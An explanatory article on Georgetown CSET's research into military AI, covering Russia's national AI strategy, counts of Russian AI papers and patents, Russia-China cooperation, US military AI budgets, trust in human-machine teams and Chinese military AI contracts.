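# Georgetown CSET's research on military AI, Russian AI and the war in Ukraine

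## The researchers, their posts and their kinds of evidence

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how governments develop and use new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), and how these affect national security. Part of that work examines what the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia want from military AI, what they pay for and what they deploy. Margarita (Rita) Konaev, a political scientist, led much of this research until she left the center, and she was its main writer on Russia. She also wrote about the war in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

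Armed forces rarely publish how well their systems work, so CSET's researchers rely mostly on open-source evidence, meaning publicly available material such as government strategies, scientific papers, budgets, contracts and press reports. The strength of their findings depends on what this material can show.

### The center, its money and its directors

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown to launch CSET. Its first head was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's advanced research agency. In August 2021 CSET announced another $42 million from the same funder, bringing its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its new director, Dewey Murdick,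 had been its head of data science. Murdick said the funding model let researchers choose the most important topics without tying themselves to short-term deliverables. That suits projects in which a team has to read thousands of papers or contracts before it knows whether they contain anything of interest.

CSET's donors have since changed. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) lists two donors of a million dollars or more, Craig Falls and Google.org. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation are in the next-highest bracket. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and Forterra, which builds self-driving systems for military vehicles, each gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less. Open Philanthropy is not listed. Some of these companies would profit if the US military bought more AI, which is relevant to CSET's recommendations on how the military should adopt it.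 However, the defense firms gave small sums for an organization of this size, and the center's main reports on Russia date from the years when Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

Helen Toner, who helped found the center, succeeded Murdick as Interim Executive Director on September 2, 2025 (CSET, 2025). She still had the interim title when she testified before a Senate committee on April 22, 2026. By July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as Executive Director, as does CSET's *Helen Toner* profile.

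### Konaev's path from urban warfare to AI

Konaev came to AI from the study of armed conflict. She holds a doctorate in political science from the University of Notre Dame and a master's degree in conflict resolution from Georgetown. According to *MWI Fellow, 2018–19*, her profile at the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, she was then researching how population growth and urbanization change the conduct of war and what happens to civilians in cities under attack. In *The Future of Warfare is Urban, and the Future is Already Here*, Konaev and Spencer (2018) used Aleppo, Mosul, Sana'a, Mogadishu and Gaza as their examples. Konaev (2019) studied urban warfare in megacities for the French Institute of International Relations. Before joining CSET, she also worked in the marketing and communications practice of Gartner, a business research firm.

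She continued to write about urban warfare while at CSET. In one article she argued that AI could supply usable intelligence in real time during fighting in cities, and so reduce casualties, friendly fire and harm to civilians. In another, she and Samuel Bendett warned that "overlooking Russia is a mistake" when it comes to military AI. In 2022 she wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Russia had overestimated its own capabilities in Ukraine and underestimated how hard it is to fight in cities.

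CSET has not published the dates of her employment. CSET's *Margarita Konaev* profile files her under alumni and gives her last title, Deputy Director of Analysis and Research Fellow, in the past tense. Her time there can only be bracketed from other records:

- October 2020: CSET published *Russian AI Research 2010-2018*, the earliest dated report on her profile.
- April 2021: CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, appointed her an adjunct senior fellow and described her as a research fellow at CSET.
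- January 2022: CSET gave her title on its team page as Associate Director of Analysis. A CSET news digest from early in the Ukraine war has "Assistant Director" instead.
- August 2023: CSET published a data brief on South Korea's AI industry, the latest dated report on her profile.

Her present post is harder to establish. CNAS's *Margarita "Rita" Konaev* page still lists her as an adjunct, but it also places her at CSET. The Atlantic Council's *Margarita Konaev* page lists her as a former nonresident senior fellow and also describes her CSET job in the present tense. None of the three organizations names a current full-time employer.

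### Her co-authors and successors

CSET does not give start and end dates for most of its other analysts either. The dates in the table are when the center's pages or reports show a person in post, so actual tenures may be longer.

| Researcher | Post at CSET | Subject | Shown in post | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Dunham | Data Scientist | Measurement from large bodies of text | January 2022 | Not on staff list |
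| Husanjot Chahal | Research Analyst | Data, AI cooperation, military uses | January 2022 | Not on staff list |
| Katerina Sedova | Research Fellow, CyberAI Project | Disinformation, Russian cyber operations | 2022 | Alumna |
| Igor Mikolic-Torreira | First Director of Analysis | Military operations and planning | January 2022 | Non-Resident Senior Scholar |
| Owen Daniels | Associate Director of Analysis | Military adaptation, AI policy | 2025–2026 | On staff |
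| Emelia Probasco | Senior Fellow | Military applications of AI | 2025–2026 | On staff |
| Sam Bresnick | Research Fellow | China's military, technology firms in war | 2025–2026 | On staff |
| Cole McFaul | Senior Research Analyst | China's military contracts | 2025–March 2026 | Not on staff list |

Three more of Konaev's co-authors, Ryan Fedasiuk, Andrew Imbrie and Emily Weinstein, are also missing from the July 2026 list. Hardly anyone who wrote the early reports on Russia and on American and Chinese military spending is still on the staff.

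Other people have continued the work on the United States and China. In September 2025 the center published a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick presented its findings in *Foreign Policy* the following month. According to CSET's *Reports* page, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco published a report in July 2026 on decision support systems, software that gathers and analyzes information to help commanders plan and decide. Kathleen Curlee also works on national security uses of AI. Their work falls under a new Director of Analysis, Cara LaPointe, who previously ran strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. In September 2026 the center was looking for someone to direct its research on national security uses of AI, according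 to its *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* notice.

CSET's research on Russia has declined more. No description on the July 2026 team page mentions the country, while two people, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, are listed as working on Chinese technology. One-line descriptions can leave things out, and some knowledge remains, since Daniels wrote with Konaev about how the Russian and Ukrainian armies adapted during the war. But other evidence also suggests a decline. In 2019 CSET translated Russia's new national AI strategy and Konaev analyzed it, and in 2022 she and Sedova supplied the center's commentary on Russian technology and cyberattacks. The seven translations near the top of CSET's publications list in July 2026 are all from Chinese. Toner's priorities for 2026 include the American and Chinese technology ecosystems and the use of AI in US national security, with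 no mention of Russia. The job notice does cover "foreign military emerging tech", which leaves room for Russian work if the new lead wants it. Until then, CSET's findings on Russian AI are best read as describing the years in which Konaev's team gathered them.

### Autonomy, automation and dual use

Much of this research turns on what counts as military AI, and two distinctions matter for the counting.

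Automation means that a machine follows fixed rules. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set height and heading is automated, because its designers decided in advance how it responds to each deviation. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose among courses of action toward a goal. A drone sent to a ridge has some autonomy if it works out a new route when it meets an obstacle. A land mine is not autonomous, even though nobody decides when it explodes, because it only responds to a trigger. Autonomy can also be confined to one function, as when a drone navigates by itself while a person selects the target.

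Autonomy is also different from AI. Software that marks vehicles in satellite photographs for an analyst may use advanced machine learning without choosing any action, while a vehicle can plan its route with search methods that involve no learning. Konaev and her colleagues covered both "autonomy and AI" in their study of Pentagon research programs, which is a broader category than either term alone. Anyone who compares totals from different studies has to check which category the researchers used. They also have to check what each study counts as human-machine teams, in which people and intelligent systems work together on a military task, because the term covers everything from a pilot with a robotic escort aircraft to a staff officer with a planning tool.

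Dual-use technology, such as image recognition, satellite navigation, computer chips and small quadcopters, has both civilian and military applications. Civilian universities and companies are therefore relevant to a researcher studying a military, because the military can draw on what they produce. Their output is also ambiguous. A method for detecting cars from the air might serve a traffic department or an artillery unit, and the published paper will often look the same in either case. In wartime, a country may depend on technology that is not in its military budget, and a commercial supplier can decide whom to help. CSET's *Big tech is expanding in Taiwan, but may not aid Taipei* (2025) presents Bresnick's contrast between the decisive support that American technology firms gave Ukraine in 2022 and the doubt over what they would do in a crisis between China and Taiwan.

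### Intent, research, purchase and use

If a military wants a drone that finds armored vehicles without an operator's help, evidence of the project may appear in a strategy, a scientific paper, a contract and a battlefield report before the drone works in combat. Researchers can use each source to answer a different question.

A government's strategy shows what it considers important, which ministries it wants to act and sometimes by when. Russia's 2019 strategy, for instance, set goals for 2024 and 2030, so outsiders can later compare them with the results. But goals are easy to announce, and one can remain in a decree for years without money or staff. Officials also write strategies partly to impress foreign rivals and to get their own bureaucracy to act.

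A paper shows that someone at a named institution, with named partners, worked on a problem, such as recognizing vehicles from the air, and reported a result. Databases hold millions of papers, which analysts can count by country, year and field, so papers are the easiest kind of evidence to turn into a trend. A rising count can reflect new incentives to publish as well as more research. In the 2010s, the Russian government raised university funding and introduced reforms, and Russian researchers published more in English as part of that effort. The counts also leave out secret military work. A published result may not hold in the field, because a program that recognizes tanks in clear photographs may fail on tanks under netting, in snow or in smoke.

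With a budget or a contract, the military has put money behind its wishes, or at least asked for it. This is better evidence of priorities than a speech. The type of document matters a great deal here:

- A budget request is what the military asks its government or legislature to fund.
- A request for proposals (RFP) invites companies to bid. It describes something the military wants and, quite possibly, does not have.
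- A contract award names a supplier and often a price. The supplier may still deliver late, deliver something poor or deliver nothing.

CSET's researchers use the term "procurement record" for a published notice of either a wish to buy or an award. In one data brief they compared records that the US Department of Defense (DOD) and the PLA published between April and November 2020. The two militaries follow different rules about what to publish and what to withhold, so a difference between their totals may reflect a difference in disclosure. CSET's leaders sometimes claim more for this evidence. The annual report for 2025 describes using PLA contracting records "to assess what China is going to do before they do it". Contracts can support such forecasts, but many military programs in every country are delayed or cancelled, and the records alone do not show which ones will be.

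Only battlefield reports provide direct evidence of use. A video of the drone striking a vehicle is good evidence that somebody flew it in combat. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the footage looks the same whether software or a pilot guided the last few hundred meters. Manufacturers and armies also choose what to release, and they release successes. Measuring how often the drone works would require knowing how many were launched and how many missed, and neither side in a war has much reason to release those figures.

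A working capability is more than any of these, because the drone has to do its job repeatedly, in bad weather and against jamming, in sufficient numbers and with crews who know how to use it. Test results or full records of performance in the field would show whether it can, but outsiders seldom see either. Analysts can get closer to an answer by combining independent sources. A strategy and a tender from the same ministry may reflect the same ambition, and a news story that repeats a company's press release adds no new evidence. A classified program can also be missing from the strategy, the journals and the procurement notices at the same time, so its absence from all of them is poor evidence that it does not exist.

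## Russian AI: strategy documents, research papers and ties with China

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy on October 10, 2019, and CSET published an English translation less than three weeks later. The strategy, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), defines AI as "a set of technological solutions" that simulates human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The definition includes communications infrastructure and data-handling services as well as software, so a ministry could count a new data center as AI. The strategy lists robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles separately, as "related areas" in which AI is a necessary component.

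The strategy has six objectives. Most of them have one target for 2024 and another for 2030:

| Objective | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Many more papers and citations in leading international journals | None |
| Software | A larger Russian contribution to open-source AI libraries | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market |
| Data | Labeled datasets available to Russian organizations on public platforms | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
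| Hardware | New data centers, and Russian processors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Those processors in wide use in Russia and abroad |
| People | Many more specialists | No shortage of specialists, and universities in leading positions worldwide |
| Regulation | The necessary legal conditions in place | A flexible regulatory system in operation |

Hardly any of this is quantified. The processor target for 2024 was the most demanding and the easiest for an outsider to check.

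### Konaev's three criticisms

In her commentary for CSET, Konaev pointed out that the strategy covers finance, industry, services and health care but not defense. She called this a significant omission because the Russian defense establishment was already working on military robots, unmanned systems, and command and reconnaissance systems that could use AI. She also said that national security was missing, which is not quite right, since paragraph 23 lists "ensuring national security and rule of law" among the goals. The priorities for basic research also include modeling collective systems "such as a bee swarm or an ant hill", which would be useful for drone swarms, although the drafters don't mention that use. The government may have kept its military plans in other documents.

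Konaev also objected to the rules on data. The strategy promises "priority access to public platforms" for "Russian public authorities and organizations". She saw this as a state-led approach to technology, in contrast to President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, which encouraged US agencies to open their data to private developers. But the clause is ambiguous, because "organizations" could include private companies, and the rule would then partly favor Russians over foreigners. The same paragraph also promises datasets that meet developers' needs.

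Her third criticism was that the strategy had no firm budget and no means of enforcement. It says a government commission will coordinate the work but doesn't name the commission's leader or members. It lists possible sources of money, from the federal budget to private investors, but gives no amounts. The decree that introduces the strategy is a little firmer. In it, Putin ordered the government to provide for AI in every draft budget from 2020 to 2030, to report to him each year, and to write an action plan with target values for 2024 and 2030. But the decree left the amounts to be set later and stated no penalty for missing a target.

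### Money, amendments and a new commission

Within weeks, Russia's Ministry of Economic Development supplied some of the missing details in *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced that the ministry would run the federal AI project. The government had signed an agreement for Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to draft the "roadmap" for the field. The economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Sberbank's chairman, Herman Gref, would co-chair a new subcommittee to coordinate ministries, companies and scientists. This arrangement answered Konaev's question about who was in charge and, since Sberbank is majority state-owned, bore out her expectation that the state and companies close to it would have to carry out most of the work.

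CSET's (2022) list of its most noteworthy Russian AI translations includes draft resolutions from January 2021 that set aside a modest $217 million for 2021 to 2023, or about $72 million a year. Nonprofit organizations were to spend it on platforms for pilot projects, grants to small AI firms and programming contests that used government data. The list also includes a report by a Russian AI think tank on the state of the industry at the end of 2020. The think tank thought Russia was falling behind other countries and recommended three to five times as much funding for AI research.

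The strategy was due for revision every three years, so a new version was due in late 2022, but Putin did not sign it until February 2024. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the revision contained about 40 pages of changes, in which new difficulties were attributed to restrictions by "unfriendly countries". These included a lack of computing capacity and skilled people, and too few Russian AI products. The 2019 strategy had promised progress on all of these by 2024, so the revision amounts to an official admission that Russia was behind.

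The revision sets numerical targets, which the original mostly lacked. By 2030, the annual market for AI services is to grow from 12 billion rubles (about $131 million) to at least 60 billion, and the annual number of AI graduates from 3,000 to 15,500. The share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55 to 80 percent. To calculate the strategy's indicators, the government has surveyed organizations and public bodies on their use of AI, according to the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. DataGuidance's *Russia* notes that the amending decree also adds definitions of newer technology, such as "large generative models".

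Two years later, Putin changed who was in charge by creating a commission directly under the president. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* reported the decree, dated February 26, 2026. The commission's tasks include coordinating the ministries, the central bank and the regions, and securing foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity to run them. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's staff, and Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, chaired its second meeting in July, according to the President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Gref attended, as did the finance minister and an adviser to the head of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The commission has more authority than the old subcommittee, but it still has to secure chips, years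 after Russia was supposed to have processors as good as any other country's.

On November 26, 2026, Putin proposed another update to the national AI strategy and a national action plan to go with it. In the accounts cited here, his proposals are again civilian. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as saying the strategy runs to 2036, although the 2024 version ended in 2030. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Putin wanted more Russian data for training Russian models and a menu on mobile devices from which users could choose a Russian model. In the speech, he also called for private money to help build data centers and for rules on what AI agents may not do without human control.

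CSET appears not to have translated the 2024 amendments. The newest Russian text on its 2022 list dates from April 2021. Readers who rely on CSET's translations therefore have the strategy as it stood before the full-scale war, the sanctions that followed and the spread of generative AI.

### Counting Russian papers

The Russian government chose papers in international journals as one of its measures of success. In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) counted the AI papers Russian scientists had published before the strategy took effect.

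Konaev and Dunham first had to decide which papers were about AI. Experts disagree about what counts as AI, and a keyword search depends on which keywords someone chooses. CSET's data scientists had instead built a classifier, a program that sorts papers automatically, and trained it on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers under subject headings. Konaev and Dunham applied it to English-language papers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly work. They kept every AI paper from 2010 to 2018 that had at least one author at a Russian institution, a total of 7,095 papers from 249 institutions. They then assigned each paper to the field for which the database gave it the highest score.

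The number of papers published each year grew more than sixfold over the period. The biggest jump came between 2014 and 2015, when the total rose from 673 to 1,003. Konaev and Dunham linked it to worldwide growth in AI research and to Project 5–100, a program to put five Russian universities among the world's top 100. Universities in the program had been under pressure to publish abroad since 2013. Papers on machine learning grew nine and a half times, those on robotics more than six times, and those on computer vision five times.

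State institutions dominate the list. The Russian Academy of Sciences appears on 1,530 of the papers, or about 22 percent, followed by the Higher School of Economics with 895 and Moscow State University with 653. Yandex, with 135, is the only company in the top 20. Sberbank is absent, even though its chairman was helping to run the government's AI policy. Companies have less reason to publish than universities do, so a count of papers can easily miss an important developer.

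Over the same years, American researchers published 271,464 AI papers and Chinese researchers published 262,112. The table shows how many papers each country published for every Russian paper.

| Field | US papers per Russian paper | Chinese papers per Russian paper |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 38 | 37 |
| Machine learning | 58 | 36 |
| Computer vision | 42 | 64 |
| Algorithms | 34 | 46 |
| Artificial intelligence (as a field label) | 23 | 22 |

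Konaev and Dunham offer several explanations. Russia spends less on research, and the state pays for nearly 70 percent of it because businesses invest so little. The country also struggles to attract and keep talented people. Scientists aged 40 to 59, usually the most productive group, make up less than a third of its researchers, compared with almost 60 percent in countries that publish a lot. Security checks are another obstacle. In 2015 the journal *Nature* reported that scientists at Moscow State University had to submit papers to the Federal Security Service (FSB) before publication, even when the work had no evident military or industrial value. University officials denied that the FSB was involved, but Russian universities generally have staff who vet what researchers send abroad.

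The brief's figures allow a rough test of these explanations. Russia had 3,075 researchers per million people, the United States 4,205 and China 1,089. With populations of roughly 145 million, 330 million and 1.4 billion, that gives the United States and China each only about three times as many researchers as Russia. Spending differs more, at about $40 billion for Russia, $476 billion for the United States and $372 billion for China (the brief's notes print "million" by mistake). Those are ratios of about 12 to 1 and 9 to 1, still far below 37 or 38. The rest of the gap presumably reflects how much of each country's research is on AI, and how much of it appears in English.

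The authors searched the database for papers with the Russian terms for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and found very few, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether Russians wrote few such papers or the database did not cover their journals. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that the center later added a major Chinese-language database to its collection, which otherwise draws on mainly English-language sources. It lists no Russian-language equivalent, so a comparison from the full collection could make Russia's research output look even smaller next to China's.

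Military research is an even larger gap in the data. Konaev and Dunham quote Nikolai Pankov, a deputy defense minister, as saying that the ministry had 388 research institutions and that most of the 279 in military schools were working on AI, robotics and similar subjects. Russian law forbids publishing research with military applications, so little of that work could appear among the 7,095 papers. The count is good evidence about Russia's universities, which were publishing more in English but still far less than their American and Chinese counterparts.

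CSET does not seem to have repeated the count for later years, so no comparable figure shows whether Russia met its 2024 publication target, or how much research it lost when scientists emigrated and Western partners withdrew after the 2022 invasion.

### Robotics patents

Patents give a partial view of the defense industry that research papers do not. *Trends in Robotics Patents* (Konaev and Abdulla, 2021) counts all filings, in any country, that go back to one original application as a single patent family, and includes only families with at least one granted patent. Russia had 1,701 of the 72,618 robotics patents granted between 2005 and 2019, or 2.3 percent, which put it sixth in the world. In military robotics it ranked third, behind the United States and China, with 76 of 446 patents, or 17 percent.

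That share is striking, but 76 patents over 15 years is only about five a year. Konaev and Abdulla warn that countries restrict patents on military technology and that Russian defense firms are especially reluctant to file, so the real number of inventions could be much higher. The patents are better evidence of priorities. One of the main recipients was the Degtyarev Plant, a state-owned weapons maker that was developing an armed ground vehicle, the Nerekhta. Only 12 of the 1,701 Russian patents had AI features, which suggests that Russian engineers were designing military robots, mostly ground vehicles, well before they had much AI to use in them.

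### Cooperation with China

Russia could make up for some of these weaknesses with China's help. The two governments declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation, with AI among the priorities. In *Headline or Trend Line?* (CSET, August 2021), Konaev, Imbrie, Fedasiuk, Weinstein, Sedova and Dunham checked these declarations against joint research papers and private investment.

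Chinese and Russian researchers wrote 296 English-language AI papers together between 2010 and 2019. The annual number increased 14-fold over the period, but the total was less than 0.1 percent of China's AI output and about 2 percent of Russia's. Chinese and American researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many papers together. Judging by CSET's ratios, Russians wrote about two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese researchers, although the number written with Americans fell in 2019, perhaps because of sanctions.

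The 2 percent figure does not fit the earlier count. If 296 papers are 2 percent of the total, Russia published about 15,000 AI papers, more than twice the 7,095 that Konaev and Dunham found. Rounding does not explain the gap, since 296 is more than 4 percent of 7,095. The later study covers one more year, but even 2,000 papers in 2019 would raise the earlier total only to about 9,000. The choice of databases probably matters too, since Konaev and Dunham used only one, for its field labels, while CSET normally combines several. But they found only 33 Russian papers in a second database that were missing from the first, so combining sources should not double the number. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the later study defined Russian AI output more broadly. The joint papers include remote sensing and control engineering among their main fields, and the 2 percent is a share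 of Russia's "overall" output, which may not be limited to English. The two totals should not be treated as a single series, but by either total, joint work with China was a small part of Russian research.

Investment was also small, and more erratic. CSET found 12 deals with disclosed values between 2016 and 2019, worth a total of $879 million, and five with undisclosed values. Most of the money went from Russia to China. Disclosed investment was $182 million in 2016, $517 million in 2017, $100 million in 2018 and $80 million in 2019. It fell to zero in 2020, then exceeded $300 million by January 2021. CSET calls this an upward trend, but disclosed investment fell every year from 2017 to 2020, and with so few deals, one large transaction can determine the trend. CSET's conclusion that cooperation was growing but limited is well supported for papers and less so for investment.

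After the invasion Russia mainly needed goods. China became the most important outside supporter of its war, buying Russian energy and supplying technology with military uses. In April 2023 the office of Ukraine's president reported a sharp rise in Chinese technology in Russian weapons, including chips in drone navigation systems, according to CDFAI, a Canadian foreign policy institute. Roundabout shipping routes, shell companies and small firms helped such parts get past sanctions. *Beijing and Moscow's Durable Authoritarian Alignment*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, argues that by early 2026 cooperation among authoritarian states was sustaining Europe's longest and deadliest land war since 1945.

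None of this contradicts what CSET measured in 2021. CSET counted joint papers and investments, which it cautioned show only parts of a much broader relationship, and neither count would include a shipment of chips. The small numbers did not mean that China would matter little to Russian military technology, because Russia can buy Chinese parts for its drones without the two countries developing any AI together.

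There are also reasons to think joint development remains limited. Russian officials dislike being the junior partner and worry about Chinese espionage and the theft of military technology, which would make them reluctant to share their best work. CEPA likewise warns against exaggerating the alliance, citing the muted Russian and Chinese responses to US military action in Venezuela and Iran.

There is much less evidence about Chinese AI software than about components. Ukrainian investigators can identify the maker of a chip in a wrecked drone from its markings, but a Russian engineer can download and adapt a Chinese image-recognition model without leaving a customs record, and the finished program may show little sign of its origin. Chinese software could therefore be more important to Russian weapons than the public record suggests, though this has not been confirmed.

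## What the US and Chinese militaries fund and buy

Far more is public about the Pentagon's research plans than about Russia's because the Pentagon has to justify its plans to Congress. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) is based on the budget justification books for fiscal year 2020, in which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) describe each program and its expected cost. The paper covers basic, applied and advanced research, but not the later stages of development.

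### Three estimates of the same budget

The books divide this research into 143 program elements. These contain 674 projects, which are made up of 2,312 smaller units that Konaev and colleagues call components. The team searched the descriptions with two lists of keywords. The autonomy list includes "swarm", "unmanned" and "human-machine teaming", and the AI list has technical terms such as "neural network" and "computer vision". They classed 789 components (34 percent) as related to autonomy and 287 (12 percent) as related to AI. Because 198 components were in both groups, 878 components, or 38 percent of the total, were related to autonomy, AI or both.

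Estimating their cost was harder. Suppose the description of a $100 million program element mentions machine learning, but only one $20 million component is about it. A separate program element on armor contains a $10 million component on neural networks. The relevant components add up to $30 million. Counting relevant program elements instead gives $100 million, which includes $80 million of unrelated work and misses the neural networks. The team's "maximum" estimate counts the relevant program elements plus any relevant projects and components outside them, which makes $110 million.

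Konaev and colleagues published all three estimates, broken down by service. Added up, they come to these totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2020:

| Method | Autonomy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Components | $15.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Program elements | $14.3 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Maximum | $23.4 billion | $11.6 billion |

The two AI totals of $5.9 billion agree only by coincidence. The Navy's components come to $2.5 billion and its program elements to $1.4 billion, while DARPA's come to $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. The component figure is probably the closest to what the military meant to spend on AI research, although it is likely too low because some projects don't break their costs down into components. The autonomy and AI columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

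The authors were "moderately confident" in the totals and advised readers to treat them as a sign of priorities, which is sensible because the totals depend heavily on definitions. DOD's own figure for AI in fiscal 2020 was $927 million, for projects under its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, a program that uses AI to analyze images. The component estimate is higher, at about $2 billion a year, because a keyword search also picks up laboratory work in programs not usually considered AI programs.

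Konaev and colleagues also concluded that the military was spending less on basic AI research than it seemed. About 80 percent of the apparent total was in three large program elements that also fund many other sciences. One of them, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, was to cost $1.15 billion from 2018 to 2024, and none of its six components included an AI keyword. The other two, at DARPA and the Navy, were to cost $6.3 billion over the same seven years, or about $900 million a year. Their identifiable AI components came to $1.3 billion over three years, or about $440 million a year, roughly half of the two programs' annual cost.

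They found that 69 percent of the AI components also concerned autonomy, and inferred that much of the military's AI research was meant for unmanned vehicles, with little left for uses such as cyber defense. This conclusion is weaker, because the keyword lists produce some of the overlap by themselves. The AI list includes "autonomous vehicle" and "classification algorithm", while the autonomy list includes "autonomous" and "algorithm", so a component with either of the longer phrases would count as both. A project on detecting intrusions into computer networks could count as autonomy research merely because its description mentioned an algorithm.

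### Trust in human-machine teams

Plans for human-machine teams appear throughout the budget books. DARPA, for example, wanted machines that would work as "trusted partners to human operators". But Konaev and colleagues found the word "trust" in only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (about 4 percent). They concluded that the military was neglecting research on trust, which such teams need to work.

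The count shows that program managers seldom used the word "trust" when they described their research to Congress, but it doesn't measure how much research on trust they were funding. A project that gets software to explain its recommendations may be about trust without using the word, while another may promise a "trusted" system and never study how people respond to it. The percentages are also a poor measure of this research because they are calculated from all 789 components, many of which may have had nothing to do with human-machine teams. CSET's researchers said they could not reliably count the ones that did. They also chose not to count words such as "robust" and "security", which are so common in military writing that a search would return many false positives.

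However, they also based their conclusion on their own reading of the program descriptions, and outside experts, including some at DOD, largely agreed with them. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a similar gap, reporting that scholars had yet to explore systematically what shapes American service members' trust in AI-enabled weapons.

The team explained why this matters in a companion report with the same main title, a "strategic assessment" by Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020). They expected AI to help the military mainly through speed, precision, coordination and endurance, and argued that soldiers who trusted it too little or too much would lose these advantages. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) reviewed the research on trust in more detail. They defined trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its task. The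 aim is calibration, meaning people trust a machine as much as its abilities in the situation warrant.

People who trust a machine too little leave a useful tool unused. In experiments for DOD, participants worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers. The participants lost trust in the mule when it made mistakes, and still rated it as less reliable after its performance improved. Other studies have found that people prefer human forecasts to algorithmic ones even when the algorithms are generally more accurate.

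On April 2, 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad when a Patriot air defense system misidentified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" for this incident and the earlier downing of a British Tornado. Konaev and colleagues add that the operators were fairly junior, poorly trained to tell friendly aircraft from missiles, and under pressure because they feared Iraqi chemical attacks. A better on-screen explanation would have addressed only some of these problems.

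*Trusted Partners* also describes a flight simulator experiment with 25 pilots. When the automation failed or loaded wrong information, such as an incorrect altitude clearance, the pilots missed it 55 percent of the time. When it falsely warned of an engine fire, all of them shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The shutdowns are understandable, because ignoring a real fire could be much worse than shutting down a healthy engine. The missed errors are better evidence of complacency, especially as the more experienced pilots were worse at noticing failures.

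Engineers can try to build trustworthy systems that show users when not to trust them. People understood the mule better when it displayed its intentions, reasoning and the likely outcome. Telling them how uncertain it was did not increase their trust further, though it did in other studies. But in 2021, the machine learning methods that were easiest to explain were generally less accurate than deep neural networks.

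Konaev and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older automation that follows fixed rules, or of simulations in which nobody's life was at risk. They acknowledge that more sophisticated systems could make people either more trusting or more wary. Their recommendation to test human-machine teams under operational conditions is therefore better supported than any prediction about how soldiers will treat a modern AI system.

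### Two counts of Chinese contracts from 2020

China publishes a total for military equipment but not how it divides the money, so CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) used procurement records. Its researchers collected 66,207 notices that the PLA and state-owned defense companies issued between late March and early December 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret. The public notices included 18,354 awards of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and got 523 matches. They removed 180 irrelevant matches, including some in which "learning" referred to military education. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

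Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The notices gave so little technical detail that the researchers often could not tell an autonomous aircraft from a remotely piloted one. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent appeared on US export control or sanctions lists.

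CSET estimated from this that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which it called a floor. The figure matches 1.9 percent of China's equipment budget of about $86 billion. But the 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, which may differ from its share of spending. The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total. If the PLA's typical equipment contract is larger than that, AI's share of spending would be below 1.9 percent. Secret programs could easily push the share back up, as the researchers point out, but public records don't show by how much. The $1.6 billion is therefore a rough guess that could be too high or too low.

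The researchers also judged that China spent about as much as the United States. They estimated Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, and cited estimates that the United States spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on military AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Because the Chinese contracts include autonomous vehicles, the fairer comparison is with the two American figures combined, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, and on that basis the United States probably spent more.

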